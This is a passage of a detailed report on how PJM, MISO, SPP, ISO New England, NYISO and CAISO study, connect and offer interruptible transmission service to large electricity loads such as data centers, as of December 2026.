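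PJM would also keep the current rules on which companies may request transmission service for a customer, and transmission owners would keep their own methods of recovering costs. PJM is addressing resource adequacy separately, partly through a special purchase of generating capacity, so a finished study would not guarantee that enough power plants exist to supply the data center.

The plan also would not bring network upgrades any sooner. PJM's basic rule is that network service cannot start until all the equipment needed for reliable operation is in place. The plan would ease this rule by offering interim and non-firm services to customers that can reduce their demand. PJM would use an existing type of study to work out how much firm service it could offer them early.

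### The members and the timetable

PJM developed the plan in about four months, and it is unclear how much its members support it. On October 23, PJM posted a notice of consultation with its Members Committee, where utilities, generators, customers and other market participants vote. The workshop record up to early November contains no vote, and PJM did not mention one when it announced the filing. A vote would only have been advisory, because PJM can change most of its tariff without its members' approval as long as it consults them.

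PJM asked FERC to allow 60 days for comments instead of the usual 21, which would make them due around January 15, 2027. PJM said that parties need the time to review the changes, and that it might improve the proposal in response to their feedback. It also asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by about March 16, 2027.

### The dispute over a combined queue

The bluntest criticism so far has come from the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy a lot of electricity. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (December 1), Miller (2026), the association's director of transmission policy, called the plan a "mega queue" that "would inject chaos" and argued that it would slow down both new power plants and customer connections.

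The volume of requests alone makes this plausible. PJM's engineers already have 220 GW of power plants to study, and utilities reported about 60 GW of large loads for the 2026 forecast. PJM told FERC in 2025 that studying large loads might delay power plants. It now argues that a single study would eliminate duplicate work and that the early financial requirements would drive out speculative projects of both kinds. If enough of them leave in the first three months, the engineers could have fewer projects to study than they do now. That depends largely on the percentages and on how many developers can afford them.

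The full study may be hard to finish in eight months. PJM said in 2025 that stability studies for large loads take about six months, which would leave little time to design and test upgrades unless engineers can do much of that work in parallel. In August, Clearway asked PJM which tools would make a one-year process possible and when PJM expected to have them. Clearway mentioned PJM's work with Google and Tapestry, an Alphabet project that develops software for power grids.

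Companies raised other objections in the summer, when they had seen only the July version. Some of these objections may no longer apply, and the companies may have changed their minds. Formal comments to FERC were not yet due on December 6.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, wrote that it was "unclear" whether the July concept met its principles, one of which was that new procedures for large loads should not slow the connection of power plants. It asked PJM to concentrate on what FERC had ordered and to pursue any wider reform through a slower, more deliberate process. Clearway also wanted a narrow solution for large loads in November and a longer discussion of everything else, but PJM decided to file the whole package.

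Camus Energy, a grid software company, was more concerned about data centers that can reduce their demand when the grid is short of capacity. Some of these sites need few or no upgrades, and Camus argued that they should not wait for a year-long study of hundreds of other projects. It asked for a separate, faster route, similar to one SPP offers. PJM has since included services for flexible loads in its plan, but its announcement did not describe a separate study for them.

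The main problem for power plant developers is risk. Clearway called a single-phase, one-year process "by itself unworkable" if developers had to commit much more money without firmer information about costs. It wrote that a developer cannot sensibly go ahead without knowing whether the connection will cost $7 million or $70 million, or whether the plant can deliver its full output in one year or in five. Investors would stay away or demand a higher return, which would make new plants more expensive.

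The August design would partly address this objection by giving developers several cost estimates before they had to post full security. The July version had only one phase. Geenex was willing to accept rough early estimates and urged PJM to prioritize speed over accuracy at that stage so that weak projects would leave sooner. But a quick estimate that later proved wrong by tens of millions of dollars would not give Clearway's investors the certainty they want.

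Clearway also warned PJM against confusing "speed to study" with "speed to power". PJM has processed more than 300 GW of power plant projects since 2020, and by March 2026 about 54 GW of mostly renewable projects had received connection agreements. After signing these agreements, developers often face construction delays and rising upgrade costs. Clearway fears that large loads could make this worse, since a power plant might have to wait for a major line that its study group needs mainly because of a data center. PJM acknowledges that power plants and transmission lines are not coming into service fast enough, but says the speed of the studies is the part its planners can influence.

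## Separate studies for large loads in MISO, SPP and the other regions

The main alternative to PJM's plan is to study large loads separately, outside the queue for power plants. SPP already does this, and MISO and ISO New England have proposed it. A study of one or a few customers can finish in three or four months, whereas PJM's joint study would take a year. The drawback is that engineers have to assume which power plants will be running when the data center opens. If they leave out a plant that another developer is planning nearby, they may recommend a transmission line that the area does not need.

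### MISO's fast review of urgent transmission projects

MISO reviews most new transmission once a year, for its regional expansion plan. A utility with a new data center customer often cannot wait for the annual review. MISO's existing Expedited Project Review lets a transmission owner submit a project early if construction has to start sooner than the annual timetable allows. MISO (2026) told FERC in May that many of these projects support new large loads.

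The transmission owner sends MISO a plan for the equipment the customer needs, and MISO checks whether the project would harm the rest of the grid. In one small project, the municipal utility in Glencoe, Minnesota, needed a substation to serve a 40 MW customer that hoped to open in spring 2026. The substation would tap an existing 115-kilovolt line. Studies had found that voltage could fall too low if the grid lost two pieces of equipment in succession, so the project included capacitors, which support voltage. The estimated cost was $6.5 million.

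MISO took up the project in its October 2025 review cycle. It posted its grid models so that other companies could check them, then simulated the loss of equipment near the new substation, both one piece at a time and two pieces in succession. It presented its results and recommendation on December 2, so the review took roughly two months (MISO 2025). But the utility did not expect to finish the substation until October 31, 2026, months after the customer hoped to open.

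The review covers only the transmission project. Any new power plant that will supply the customer goes through a different queue, and MISO does not promise the customer any generation.

Utilities now use this route for a large share of the region's growth. According to MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026), expedited projects supported 0.9 GW of new large loads in 2023, 2.7 GW in 2024 and 9.7 GW in 2025. The figure for the 2026 plan is 26.4 GW, more than a fifth of the region's 2025 summer peak of 121 GW, although some of those customers may never build. MISO had approved 17.8 GW of that by the summer. Of the plan's 546 projects, 104 came through the expedited review. MISO's slides do not give a deadline for the review, so it is hard to tell whether this volume has slowed it down.

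Some utilities argue that the main delay comes later, when MISO and SPP invite companies to bid for the right to build certain lines. In an April complaint to FERC, the ROFR Coalition (2026), a group of utilities that wants to end this bidding, said the bidding delays the connection of large loads and power plants and raises costs for customers in both regions. (A "right of first refusal", or ROFR, lets the local utility build a line without competition.) MISO replied that utilities can use the expedited review to start urgent projects early. That is a good answer for a substation like Glencoe's, but probably a weaker one for a long regional line that several data centers need.

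### MISO's parallel study of a load and its power plant

MISO's annual plan counts a new power plant only after its developer has signed a connection agreement, according to New Project Media's *MISO developing expedited queue process for large loads*. Because power plants usually take much longer to study than loads, engineers may have to study a data center as if the plant that will supply it did not exist. MISO argued that this raises upgrade costs and could make rates unreasonable.

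On October 2, 2026, MISO asked FERC to approve the Large Load Addition Resource Study (LARS), a new process for studying a large load at the same time as the new generation that would serve it. The two studies would remain separate but use the same assumptions, and engineers would pass results from one to the other.

Suppose a 300 MW data center has a contract with a 400 MW gas plant elsewhere in the state. In MISO, the engineers studying the data center would include the gas plant in their model, and the engineers studying the plant would include the data center. PJM's plan would put both projects in the same model as every other project in their cycle. MISO would be less likely to notice that a third project nearby could share an upgrade with them, but it would have far fewer projects to study at once.

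MISO's August slides set out draft conditions for entry:

- The company that supplies the data center with power submits the application. An independent power producer can take part only together with that company.
- The plant has a firm contract to sell its output to the load.
- Both are in the same local resource zone, which generally means the same state.
- The plant's rated capacity is no more than 150% of what the load needs.
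- The plant can start commercial operation within three years.
- The developer controls the whole site, and the transmission owner has confirmed the connection point.

Some of these terms changed while MISO was drafting the proposal. New Project Media reported in July that plants would have six years to start operating. The minimum load was 250 MW in both July and August, but Howland reported that the filed version covers loads above 200 MW. Other filed terms may also differ from the draft.

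At the end of the 120 days, the data center's supplier would have an approved transmission project, and the power plant would have the right to send its output to the grid. Modo Energy's *MISO proposes a fast track interconnection queue for 30 co-located data centers* (2026) predicts that the plant would also receive its connection agreement within those 120 days.

Under the July draft, a developer would pay a $250,000 application fee and $30,000 for each megawatt to enter. The developer of a 450 MW plant, the largest allowed for a 300 MW data center, would owe $13.5 million plus the fee and a study deposit. Modo Energy calculated an upfront cost of $15.7 million for a 500 MW project, 3.6 times the cost of entering MISO's ordinary queue for power plants. But most of that money would be refundable until the developer signed the connection agreement, so a developer with enough cash could enter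 and leave without losing much. If the data center withdrew, the plant would have to go to the ordinary queue.

MISO would also limit the number of projects. Modo Energy described three cycles a year, each with up to ten pairs of loads and plants. Thirty pairs at the draft minimum of 250 MW would come to 7.5 GW of load a year. Many data centers are larger than the minimum, and the expedited review would probably handle much of the region's growth. A developer that just missed a cycle could wait up to four months for the next one, which would roughly double the advertised 120 days.

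#### How much time the parallel study would save

How much time the new study would save depends on what counts as the current process. MISO's slides give the current time as 180 days or more, which would mean a saving of at least two months. New Project Media gave it as 18 months, which would mean a saving of more than a year. Neither source explains the difference, but the longer figure may include more of the power plant's time in the ordinary queue.

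MISO has some reason to think it can meet the deadline. In February 2025, it began using software to automate the first phase of its power plant studies. That phase had once taken up to two years, but with the software MISO finished it in 54 business days for its 2025 group of 202 requests totaling 56 GW. A cycle with only ten pairs would be much smaller.

The software automates power flow studies, which show whether lines would overload, but MISO would also require electromagnetic transient studies of the data center and, where appropriate, of solar, wind and battery projects. These studies simulate voltage and current in very small time steps to show how electronic equipment reacts to a fault. They require detailed models from the equipment's manufacturers, and a developer that cannot supply an accurate model may delay its own study.

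#### Objections from states and power producers

On October 23, clean energy trade groups, ratepayer advocates and eleven of the region's state utility commissions told FERC they opposed the plan. Critics said it lacks protections for ratepayers and favors vertically integrated utilities over independent power producers (Howland, 2026, *Clean energy groups, states oppose MISO's large load-generation study plan*).

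The draft conditions explain the second complaint. A vertically integrated utility that serves a data center can pair it with one of its own planned plants and submit the application itself. An independent producer must win a contract and then persuade the utility, which may be its competitor, to apply. Modo Energy also noted that MISO had borrowed draft language from an earlier fast track for power plants, and that the same kind of exclusion carried over.

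MISO argues that the conditions tie each plant to a real customer. New Project Media reported that MISO would use the firm contracts to verify that a plant is critical to serving its load. MISO also asked its members in July how to guard against speculative applications. These are good reasons to require a contract, but weaker reasons to give the utility control of the application, since a producer with a signed contract could show that its customer is real without the utility's help.

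The opposition of eleven state commissions matters because states in most of the MISO region approve the power plants that utilities build and the rates that pay for them. A utility could finish the study in 120 days and then spend much longer on its state case.

The parallel study is still a proposal, as far as published reports show. The usual 60-day notice period for MISO's filing ended on December 1, but whether FERC ruled by then is unconfirmed.

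### What MISO filed in November

A 100 MW data center would be too small for the parallel study, and a larger one might not come with a new power plant. MISO's November 16 response to the show cause order, also only a proposal, covers large loads more generally. MISO said in August that it planned to file an application and study process with clear milestones, measures to prevent costs from shifting to other customers, and a new service for flexible loads.

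In a separate proposal from the summer, MISO defined a large load as one above 50 MW. It also created a narrower category, "computational loads", for large loads with at least 25 MW of information technology equipment, Howland reported. The narrower category lets MISO apply some requirements to data centers but not to a steel mill of the same size.

FERC also suggested its 60-to-90-day study deadline to MISO, according to *FERC Show Cause Order to MISO* (2026), slides from the Organization of MISO States, a group of the region's state regulators. The deadline in MISO's November tariff text is unconfirmed, as is how the work will be divided between MISO and the utilities. Under FERC's usual schedule, comments on the filing are due on December 7, so formal objections may only be starting to arrive.

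### SPP's High Impact Large Load study

SPP is further along than the other operators because it proposed its study (SPP, 2025) months before FERC's June orders. FERC approved the study unanimously, and it took effect on January 15, 2026.

Before then, SPP treated a data center much like any other change to a point where the grid delivers power. The customer's supplier asked to add or modify a delivery point, and SPP studied how the change would affect its transmission system and whether the grid needed additional upgrades, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts SPP's Large Load Interconnection Process* (2026). The new process adds closer study and ongoing operating requirements for customers that SPP calls High Impact Large Loads.

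SPP puts a commercial or industrial site in this category at 50 MW if it connects above 69 kilovolts, and at 10 MW if it connects at a lower voltage (Wright & Talisman, *The HILLs Have Ayes*, 2026). FERC's later definition leaves out the lower-voltage sites. SPP's 10 MW threshold makes engineering sense because a 15 MW computing site can disturb a weak local line more than a 60 MW site disturbs a strong one. It also means that some fairly small factories have to go through the process.

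The supplier applies to SPP and pays a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 study deposit. SPP can require up to three extra studies, depending on the site. If one of them is an electromagnetic transient study, the deposit rises by $200,000. FERC approved the tariff containing these terms in its *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026).

A 300 MW data center that needs the electromagnetic study would therefore pay $310,000, or about $1,000 per megawatt. Under MISO's draft, a power plant would pay about thirty times as much per megawatt to enter the parallel study, a charge meant to keep out developers that are not serious. SPP mainly uses the money it collects to pay for engineering, and its deposit is too small to discourage a speculative request by itself.

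The American Public Power Association reported that SPP announced a 90-day process to study and approve large loads. The process is open to loads that bring new generation, on site or nearby, and to loads that will rely on existing or planned generation. A companion process covers new power plants for these customers. Since July 1, SPP has also offered conditional service, which it can interrupt until upgrades are ready.

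In a concurrence with the January order, Commissioner David Rosner praised SPP's "pragmatic steps to support economic growth". He wrote that the new processes would help SPP identify large loads efficiently, connect the generation they need and protect reliability.

Five months later, FERC still included SPP in its show cause orders. This was consistent with its January decision, which covered only whether the proposed study was just and reasonable. In June, FERC asked about SPP's whole tariff, including questions that a good study process does not settle, such as who pays for upgrades.

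In its July report to FERC, SPP argued that its existing programs, including the large-load study, together address the need for generation to serve new large loads, and that its tariff needed no immediate overhaul, according to Climate Solutions Law. This argument covered only resource adequacy. SPP made three further filings in November, all still proposed, so it evidently accepted that other parts of the tariff needed work.

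### New England's plan for customers that have not arrived

ISO New England has less experience with data centers than PJM or MISO, but it has proposed a detailed process. *Planning for Large Loads in New England* (McBride, 2026), presented at a symposium for the region's regulators, describes the current process. A large customer discusses feasibility with the local utility, applies for service and a system impact study, and then commits to construction.

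Under the proposal, a customer of 50 MW or more would apply for one of three kinds of transmission service. ISO New England could limit two of them when local power prices are high. The customer would pay a nonrefundable $50,000 application fee and a $150,000 study deposit. ISO New England would complete the study in 90 days, according to a Headwaters Wire report on the operator's October summary of the plan.

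The study would take longer than 90 days if it required an electromagnetic transient analysis, or if engineers had to study several projects together as a cluster. These exceptions could cover many data centers. A data center is full of electronic power supplies, the kind of equipment that an electromagnetic analysis examines. If ISO New England requires that analysis for most large computing sites, the 90-day limit will apply mainly to factories and other conventional customers. The October summary did not give a deadline for the longer studies.

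New England can wait until June 2027 to start its new process because, as ISO New England told FERC in July, the region has healthy reserves of generation. ISO New England filed jointly with market participants and transmission owners, which suggests that these groups had already settled many of their differences over the study. The rule requiring large loads to bring new generating capacity is still under discussion and is more likely to cause disputes.

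### New York's existing study and earlier filing

NYISO already studies how large loads affect its grid, so it had less to develop. It published an updated procedure for these system impact studies on November 7, 2025. In comments to FERC two weeks later, NYISO (2025) listed two projects for 2026: improving models of flexible large loads and reviewing how large loads fit into reliability planning.

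NYISO was already revising its large load interconnection process before the June orders. It had planned to draft a proposal in the summer, hold committee votes in November and file in December, according to JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*. The orders set a November deadline, which seems to have sped up the reform by about a month.

NYISO also raised concerns about legal limits in its 2025 comments, citing a FERC decision that rejected a large-load tariff from Tri-State, a power cooperative in the West, because parts of it appeared to interfere with retail rates. A grid operator that writes detailed rules for individual data centers faces the same risk. New York's governor has also told the state's public service department to make connections fast and predictable while protecting ratepayers from upgrade costs. NYISO's filing is still a proposal,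 and its study deadline is not confirmed.

### California's slower growth

In California, local utilities study how to connect new customers, and CAISO plans the wider grid using demand forecasts from the California Energy Commission. This works reasonably well when growth is gradual. The commission expects data centers to add 1.8 GW to CAISO's grid by 2030 and 4.9 GW by 2040. For a single annual plan, MISO's utilities proposed expedited projects to serve more than five times the 2040 figure, although a forecast of actual demand is a stricter measure than a list of planned loads.

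CAISO also has over 2.5 GW more generation than its reliability standard requires, according to its July report to FERC, now that the state has added nearly 36 GW of capacity since 2020. CAISO said it faced no systemic shortfall and that the priority was to finish the power plants and transmission lines planners had already identified.

CAISO has been in less of a hurry because of the surplus, but the surplus does not resolve FERC's concern about studies. In its June order to CAISO, FERC (2026) cited complaints that large loads were not connecting to the transmission system efficiently. CAISO's November filing is proposed, and its study deadline is not confirmed.

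### How the study times compare

SPP's 90 days and ISO New England's standard 90 days fall within the range FERC suggested in June. MISO's parallel study would take a month longer than FERC's upper limit but also cover a power plant.

The deadlines cover slightly different steps. SPP's includes approval, and MISO's ends with rights for both the load and the plant. None includes the local utility's engineering work or construction.

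| Region and process | Previous or current study time | New study time | Status on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, joint study | One to two years for power plants; no deadline for large loads | About one year | Proposed |
| MISO, Expedited Project Review | No deadline given; about two months in the Glencoe case | No change | In force |
| MISO, parallel study | 180 days or more | 120 days | Proposed; FERC ruling not confirmed |
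| MISO, November application and study process | No deadline confirmed | Not confirmed | Proposed |
| SPP, High Impact Large Load study | No deadline confirmed | 90 days | In force since January 15, 2026 |
| ISO New England | No deadline confirmed | 90 days; longer with an electromagnetic or cluster study | Proposed; would start June 1, 2027 |
| NYISO | No deadline confirmed | Not confirmed | Proposed |
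| CAISO | No deadline confirmed | Not confirmed | Proposed |

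## Grid service that can be interrupted until upgrades are built

After a 90-day study, a developer knows which lines and transformers a data center needs, but the utility may take years to build them. Interruptible service lets the data center open in the meantime, provided it cuts its power use when the grid operator tells it to. SPP has offered such a service since July 2026. FERC has ordered PJM to create three, but PJM does not appear to sell any of them yet.

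### How a site can open before its upgrades

Engineers plan firm service around the hours when the grid is under the most strain. In a hypothetical example, a developer asks to connect a 300 MW data center to a line that can safely carry 1,000 MW, even if a nearby line fails. The line's existing customers use as much as 900 MW on the hottest afternoons. The data center would raise that peak to 1,200 MW, so firm service requires a new line. But the existing customers use more than 700 MW in only 200 hours a year. In the other 8,560 hours, the line has room for the whole data center.

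A data center that can cut back in those 200 hours could open without waiting for the new line. On the hottest afternoons, it would have to cut its demand by 200 MW. If the cuts averaged 100 MW, it would forgo 20,000 megawatt-hours a year, about 0.8% of what it would otherwise use.

The site would still need a finished substation and enough generation on the grid to supply it. A region needs all its power plants only near peak demand, so it usually has spare generation in most other hours.

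### SPP's conditional service

FERC accepted SPP's Conditional High Impact Large Load Service on June 5, 2026. The service is open to sites that go through SPP's special large-load study, which have a minimum size of 10 or 50 MW, depending on voltage. Critical loads have to use other routes, according to *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*, an article from Certrec, a company that advises on grid compliance.

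SPP normally requires a supplier to have enough generation for its customers, and those power plants often need their own network upgrades, Utility Dive reported. A data center may therefore be waiting for a power plant, the lines that connect the plant, and the lines that serve its own site. With conditional service, SPP uses spare transmission capacity to supply the site until all of this work is finished. The service can also cover part of a site, so a supplier with firm service for 100 MW of a 300 MW data center could seek conditional service for the other 200 MW.

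SPP can cut conditional service when the transmission system is constrained or in an emergency. Certrec reports that customers with this service rank equally with those who hold monthly non-firm point-to-point service, and below everyone with firm service. Natasha Henderson, SPP's senior director of grid asset utilization, said on SPP's blog that the reason for its large-load programs is "speed to reliable power," but that the conditional service is not firm.

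The rules for large loads that took effect in January let SPP enforce cuts in demand. Each site must send live data on its demand and give the transmission operator a way to disconnect it remotely. In normal operation, a site may not change its demand by more than 20 MW a minute, so a 300 MW data center would take at least 15 minutes to shut down, though SPP can order a faster change.

A customer can keep conditional service for no more than seven years. FERC said the limit gives customers a reason to line up power plants and complete the upgrades they need for firm service. Without it, some might never pay for either and rely indefinitely on capacity that other customers had paid for.

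The limit also creates a risk that the customer cannot fully control. The slowest transmission lines take about a decade to build. If a data center opens two years after its utility starts work on such a line, its conditional service would run out a year before the line is ready. Certrec notes that customers who have not secured firm service by the end of the term lose their eligibility.

SPP is also developing what it calls Price Adaptive Load Service, another option for large loads willing to accept curtailment, according to Utility Dive.

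### The three services FERC required in PJM

PJM's new services grew out of the dispute over data centers that share a power plant's grid connection. On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable, partly because the tariff offered no transmission service suited to co-located customers able to limit how much power they took from the grid. FERC ordered PJM to add three services alongside ordinary network service. On June 18, 2026, FERC set many of the terms for these services and opened the services to customers with generators behind their own meters. *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (National Law Review, 2026) summarizes the terms.

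Interim non-firm service is for a customer that wants full network service but has to wait for network upgrades. PJM would supply the site when it can do so reliably, then automatically move it to full network service when the upgrades are complete. FERC gave PJM more discretion over studies for this interim service than over those for permanent services because the arrangement is temporary.

With firm contract demand, a customer reserves a fixed number of megawatts for at least a year. PJM plans the grid for that amount and buys generating capacity to match. It does not have to supply anything above the reservation, according to Mondaq. PJM must study these requests in the same group process it uses for network service, so a small reservation may reduce the upgrades a site needs without letting it skip the queue.

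Non-firm contract demand lets a customer pay for grid power as it needs it, but PJM does not have to deliver if the grid lacks capacity. PJM had wanted to offer it only while the customer's own generator was out of service. FERC rejected that condition and required PJM to make the service available every day, whenever firm customers do not need the capacity (Wilson, Li and Grostefon 2026, *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*). Customers do not have to reserve any non-firm service. The transmission owners had proposed capping the price at the firm rate, but FERC told them to propose a lower cap or offer discounts.

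Both contract demand services are permanent options, unlike SPP's seven-year service. A customer with firm contract demand cannot switch to the non-firm version for five years and must give 42 months' notice to end its firm service. FERC wanted to stop customers from changing services to suit market conditions after PJM had bought capacity for them. The incentive to switch could be large. Wilson and colleagues report that the price PJM pays generators to be available rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/2025 to $269.92 for 2025/2026. At those prices, capacity for a 100 MW reservation would rise from about $1.1 million a year to $9.9 million, before any allowance for reserves.

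PJM would cut both interim and non-firm contract demand customers before cutting those with firm service or using its pre-emergency program, in which participating customers reduce their demand. FERC found that PJM had not adequately explained which of its non-firm customers it would cut first.

### What happens when a data center's generator fails

A 1,000 MW data center is next to a gas plant with three 300 MW units, and the data center's supplier has reserved 100 MW of firm contract demand. On an ordinary day, the plant supplies 900 MW and the grid supplies the other 100 MW. PJM has to plan for only the 100 MW of firm contract demand.

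One of the gas units then fails. The data center is still using 1,000 MW, but its plant is producing only 600 MW, so the site draws the other 400 MW from the grid, four times its reservation. Its control equipment has to bring that back to the reserved 100 MW by shutting down 300 MW of computing and cooling, or by moving it to batteries and backup generators. If all three units fail, the site has to shut down or back up 900 MW.

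The supplier could reduce this risk by also reserving 900 MW of non-firm service. If the plant fails on a mild night, the data center may then run entirely on grid power. But if it fails on the hottest afternoon of the year, PJM could refuse the extra 900 MW, and the site would drop to 100 MW.

| What the supplier has bought for the 1,000 MW site | Supply after the whole plant fails, if the grid has room | Supply after the whole plant fails, if the grid is strained |
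|---|---|---|
| 100 MW of firm contract demand | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 100 MW of firm and 900 MW of non-firm contract demand | 1,000 MW | As little as 100 MW |
| Interim non-firm service for 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | As little as zero |
| Ordinary network service for 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |

In a severe emergency, PJM can also cut firm customers. In an April brief to FERC, PJM (2026) argued that interim customers should not have access to their co-located generation while PJM is curtailing them. If that rule applied, a data center could lose all its power while the plant next door kept running, presumably to supply other customers. FERC's ruling on this point is unconfirmed.

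FERC requires automatic equipment because it doubted that penalties alone would keep customers within their limits. The customer pays for any studies needed to design the equipment, and PJM and the transmission owner must approve it. If the design includes a special protection scheme, which disconnects load automatically when a specified fault occurs, the scheme must be fully redundant so one broken part cannot disable it.

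If the site draws 400 MW against a 100 MW reservation, it pays a penalty under FERC's framework at twice the firm contract demand rate. The penalty applies to every hour in which the site exceeds its limit for even one five-minute interval, and it rises with repeated violations. The money goes to customers that stayed within their limits.

A customer can also lose the service. Wilson and colleagues report that the first misoperation of the control equipment suspends the service for up to 120 days, and the second ends the agreement. PJM would also end the agreement if a customer twice failed to follow an instruction to cut back, though it had proposed to do so after one failure. The customer could still take ordinary network service, but only after the utility completed any required upgrades, so a data center that opened before they were finished could lose its grid supply for years.

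The site would also pay for some grid services based on its full 1,000 MW, no matter how little it reserved. These include regulation, which balances supply and demand from moment to moment, and black start, which restores the grid after a blackout.

### Extending the services to sites without a power plant

In its June order on large loads, FERC asked PJM why a flexible data center without its own power plant should not have the same three choices.

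PJM's proposed Fast Energization plan, filed on November 16, includes new services for flexible loads. PJM Inside Lines describes them as open to customers with their own generation and to those that can reduce their demand instead. The detailed terms for sites without generation are unconfirmed.

If PJM uses the same structure as for co-located customers, the 300 MW data center in the first example could reserve 100 MW of firm contract demand, which the existing line can carry even at the peak, and take the other 200 MW as non-firm service. It might then never need the new line that full firm service would require. If it wanted all 300 MW to be firm, it could take interim service until the new line was finished. In both cases, it would have to be able to do without some grid power at short notice, even though it has no power plant next door.

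The legal basis for cutting off individual customers may also be disputed. Exelon (2026), which owns several utilities in PJM, argued in March that interruptible service for a specific customer is a term of retail service, which states regulate. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC later rejected PJM's plan to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation, partly because it intruded on state authority. The new transmission services are probably legally safer because a supplier chooses to buy them and accepts the limits in return for a faster start.

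FERC asked the other operators similar questions. The June orders cover both interim non-firm service and longer-term services for flexible loads, according to White & Case. MISO planned to include a service for flexible loads in its November filing. ISO New England would base cuts under two of its proposed services on local power prices. Those cuts could come at different hours from SPP's, because prices can rise well before the grid reaches an emergency.

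The November filings from MISO, NYISO and CAISO are proposals. It is unconfirmed how often MISO could interrupt its flexible customers, or whether NYISO and CAISO included an interim service in theirs.

### What a data center can buy today

SPP's conditional service is the only one of these new services confirmed to be in effect. PJM originally proposed to start all three of its services on June 1, 2029, saying it needed the time to fit them into its capacity market and change its software. FERC called the issues urgent and told PJM to explain whether any of the services could start sooner.

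On July 28, PJM asked for more time to write most of the remaining terms but promised to file the terms for interim service on August 17, according to FERC's *Notice of Extension of Time* (2026). Constellation supported the request on the understanding that PJM would file a complete set of interim terms that day, and PJM agreed. PJM's *Special TOA-AC Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists a vote by the transmission owners on the related tariff changes for the same date. It is unconfirmed whether FERC has accepted the interim terms or when a customer could first use the service.

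Suppliers in PJM can already buy non-firm point-to-point service, but it is a poor substitute for the interim service because it does not convert automatically to firm network service once upgrades are finished.

| Service | Customers it covers | Status on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPP conditional service | Large loads waiting for generation or upgrades | In force since July 1, 2026 |
| PJM interim non-firm service | Sites with their own generation that are waiting for upgrades | Ordered by FERC; acceptance of PJM's detailed terms and start date not confirmed |
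| PJM firm and non-firm contract demand | Sites with their own generation | Ordered by FERC; remaining tariff terms proposed |
| PJM services for flexible loads | Sites that can reduce demand | Proposed |
| MISO service for flexible loads | Flexible large loads | Proposed; terms not confirmed |
| ISO New England limited services | Customers of 50 MW or more | Proposed; would start June 1, 2027 |
| NYISO and CAISO | Not confirmed | Large-load filings proposed; flexible service not confirmed |

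### How many hours a customer might lose

There is little operating evidence on how often these customers will have to cut back. SPP's service is five months old, and PJM's has no confirmed customers. FERC and Certrec mention a limit on how many years the SPP service can last, but no limit on how many hours SPP may interrupt it.

In its first summer with the service, SPP issued resource advisories for the eastern part of its system on July 18 and July 24, citing possible high demand, low wind and solar output, and power plant outages, according to DOE's *Order No. 202-26-37* (2026). These advisories warn that supplies may become tight. They do not mean that SPP cut anyone's service, so they are only a rough guide to interruptions.

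The number of hours also depends on who else connects. In the earlier example, one 300 MW data center had to cut back whenever the line's existing customers used more than 700 MW. If a second 300 MW site takes interruptible service on the same line, the line has room for both only when existing customers use less than 400 MW, which could happen on spring nights but almost never in summer. An estimate of 200 hours might therefore be accurate when the first data center signs but far too low three years later.

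Equipment failures and construction delays could have a similar effect. A damaged transformer can take a long time to replace, and a utility may have to take a line out of service to build the upgrade that the customer is waiting for. A customer therefore needs to know how many hours its service is likely to be interrupted in a bad year as well as in an average one.

Better evidence should come from PJM, which FERC told to propose an annual public report on how often, and by how much, it curtails interim and non-firm customers in each zone. The report could also show how often PJM refuses requests for non-firm service, which matters because a refusal may deprive a customer of as much power as a curtailment.

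### Reducing demand or running backup generators

Companies and trade groups, including the data center developer Verrus and the Clean Energy Buyers Association, told FERC that some large loads can change their consumption quickly and in ways operators can verify. Changing consumption is easiest for computing that can wait, such as jobs that a company can pause and resume. A site that serves live users has less flexibility, unless its owner can move the work to another location.

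Many data centers could instead keep computing and switch to backup power. In a May 2025 presentation, PJM (2025) gave on-site diesel units as an example of how large loads might reduce their demand on the grid. Either approach relieves the lines, but diesel units pollute the local air, and air permits often limit how long backup generators may run. A data center that could run its generators through a few short interruptions might exceed that limit during a week of daily ones.

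DOE's July order covers backup generation in SPP only as a last resort, just before or during the most serious level of energy emergency. SPP would normally interrupt service to conditional customers earlier, because they rank below firm customers. A data center that plans to run on diesel during every interruption therefore also needs permission to use its generators in less severe conditions.

PJM initially preferred to give large loads ordinary network service. In a presentation, it argued that this would be simpler to operate, more reliable for the customer and less dependent on protective equipment. It also pointed out that network customers can still offer to reduce demand when the grid is short of power. These arguments are sensible if the grid can supply the whole site, but they do not help a data center that would have to wait four years for a line.

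Exelon supported testing the idea but called one of the tasks "very technically challenging". It said PJM would have to develop the tools and procedures because cutting a large site's power has effects beyond one utility's territory. It also asked for information on pilot projects elsewhere that could show whether this flexibility works in practice. Berkeley Lab (2026), a federal research laboratory, lists flexible interconnection as a possible way to connect large loads faster.

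### What customers and lenders stand to risk

Customers have a strong reason to accept some interruptions. Oracle told FERC that difficulty getting enough energy causes some of its most significant and widespread delays in siting US data centers. Microsoft and other commenters said that planning for flexible demand could postpone or reduce network upgrades. Constellation supported new services for flexible customers. These comments show interest, but a company that supports interruptible service in principle may still refuse to use it for its most important computing.

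In a simple comparison, starting early with interruptible service is better than waiting for the line, provided the data center can use the power productively and the interruptions do not damage its business with customers. The 300 MW data center in the example would lose about 0.8% of its energy each year to interruptions. If it waited, it would get no energy for four years. Even with ten times as many interruptions, it would still get most of its energy.

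Lenders may be harder to satisfy, though there is little public evidence of how they view these services. A data center loan usually depends on income from tenants, who may want uninterrupted computing regardless of grid conditions. If the data center has promised them that, the lender would need to know who pays when an interruption breaks the promise. Clearway warned that uncertain grid access deters investors in power plants, and the same is probably true for data centers.

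The borrower can reduce the risk, at added cost, by installing more backup power or reserving some firm service for computing that cannot stop. Neither helps much if SPP's seven-year term expires before the line is ready or PJM ends the service after a second equipment failure. A lender may therefore care more about the construction schedule and the reliability of the control equipment than about a forecast of 100 or 200 lost hours a year.

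## Power plants built to serve a nearby data center

A developer can reduce the need for new power lines by building a power plant close to the data center. SPP has offered a faster study for such plants since January 2026, and MISO proposed one in August. FERC has ordered PJM to write rules for plants that share their grid connection with a data center.

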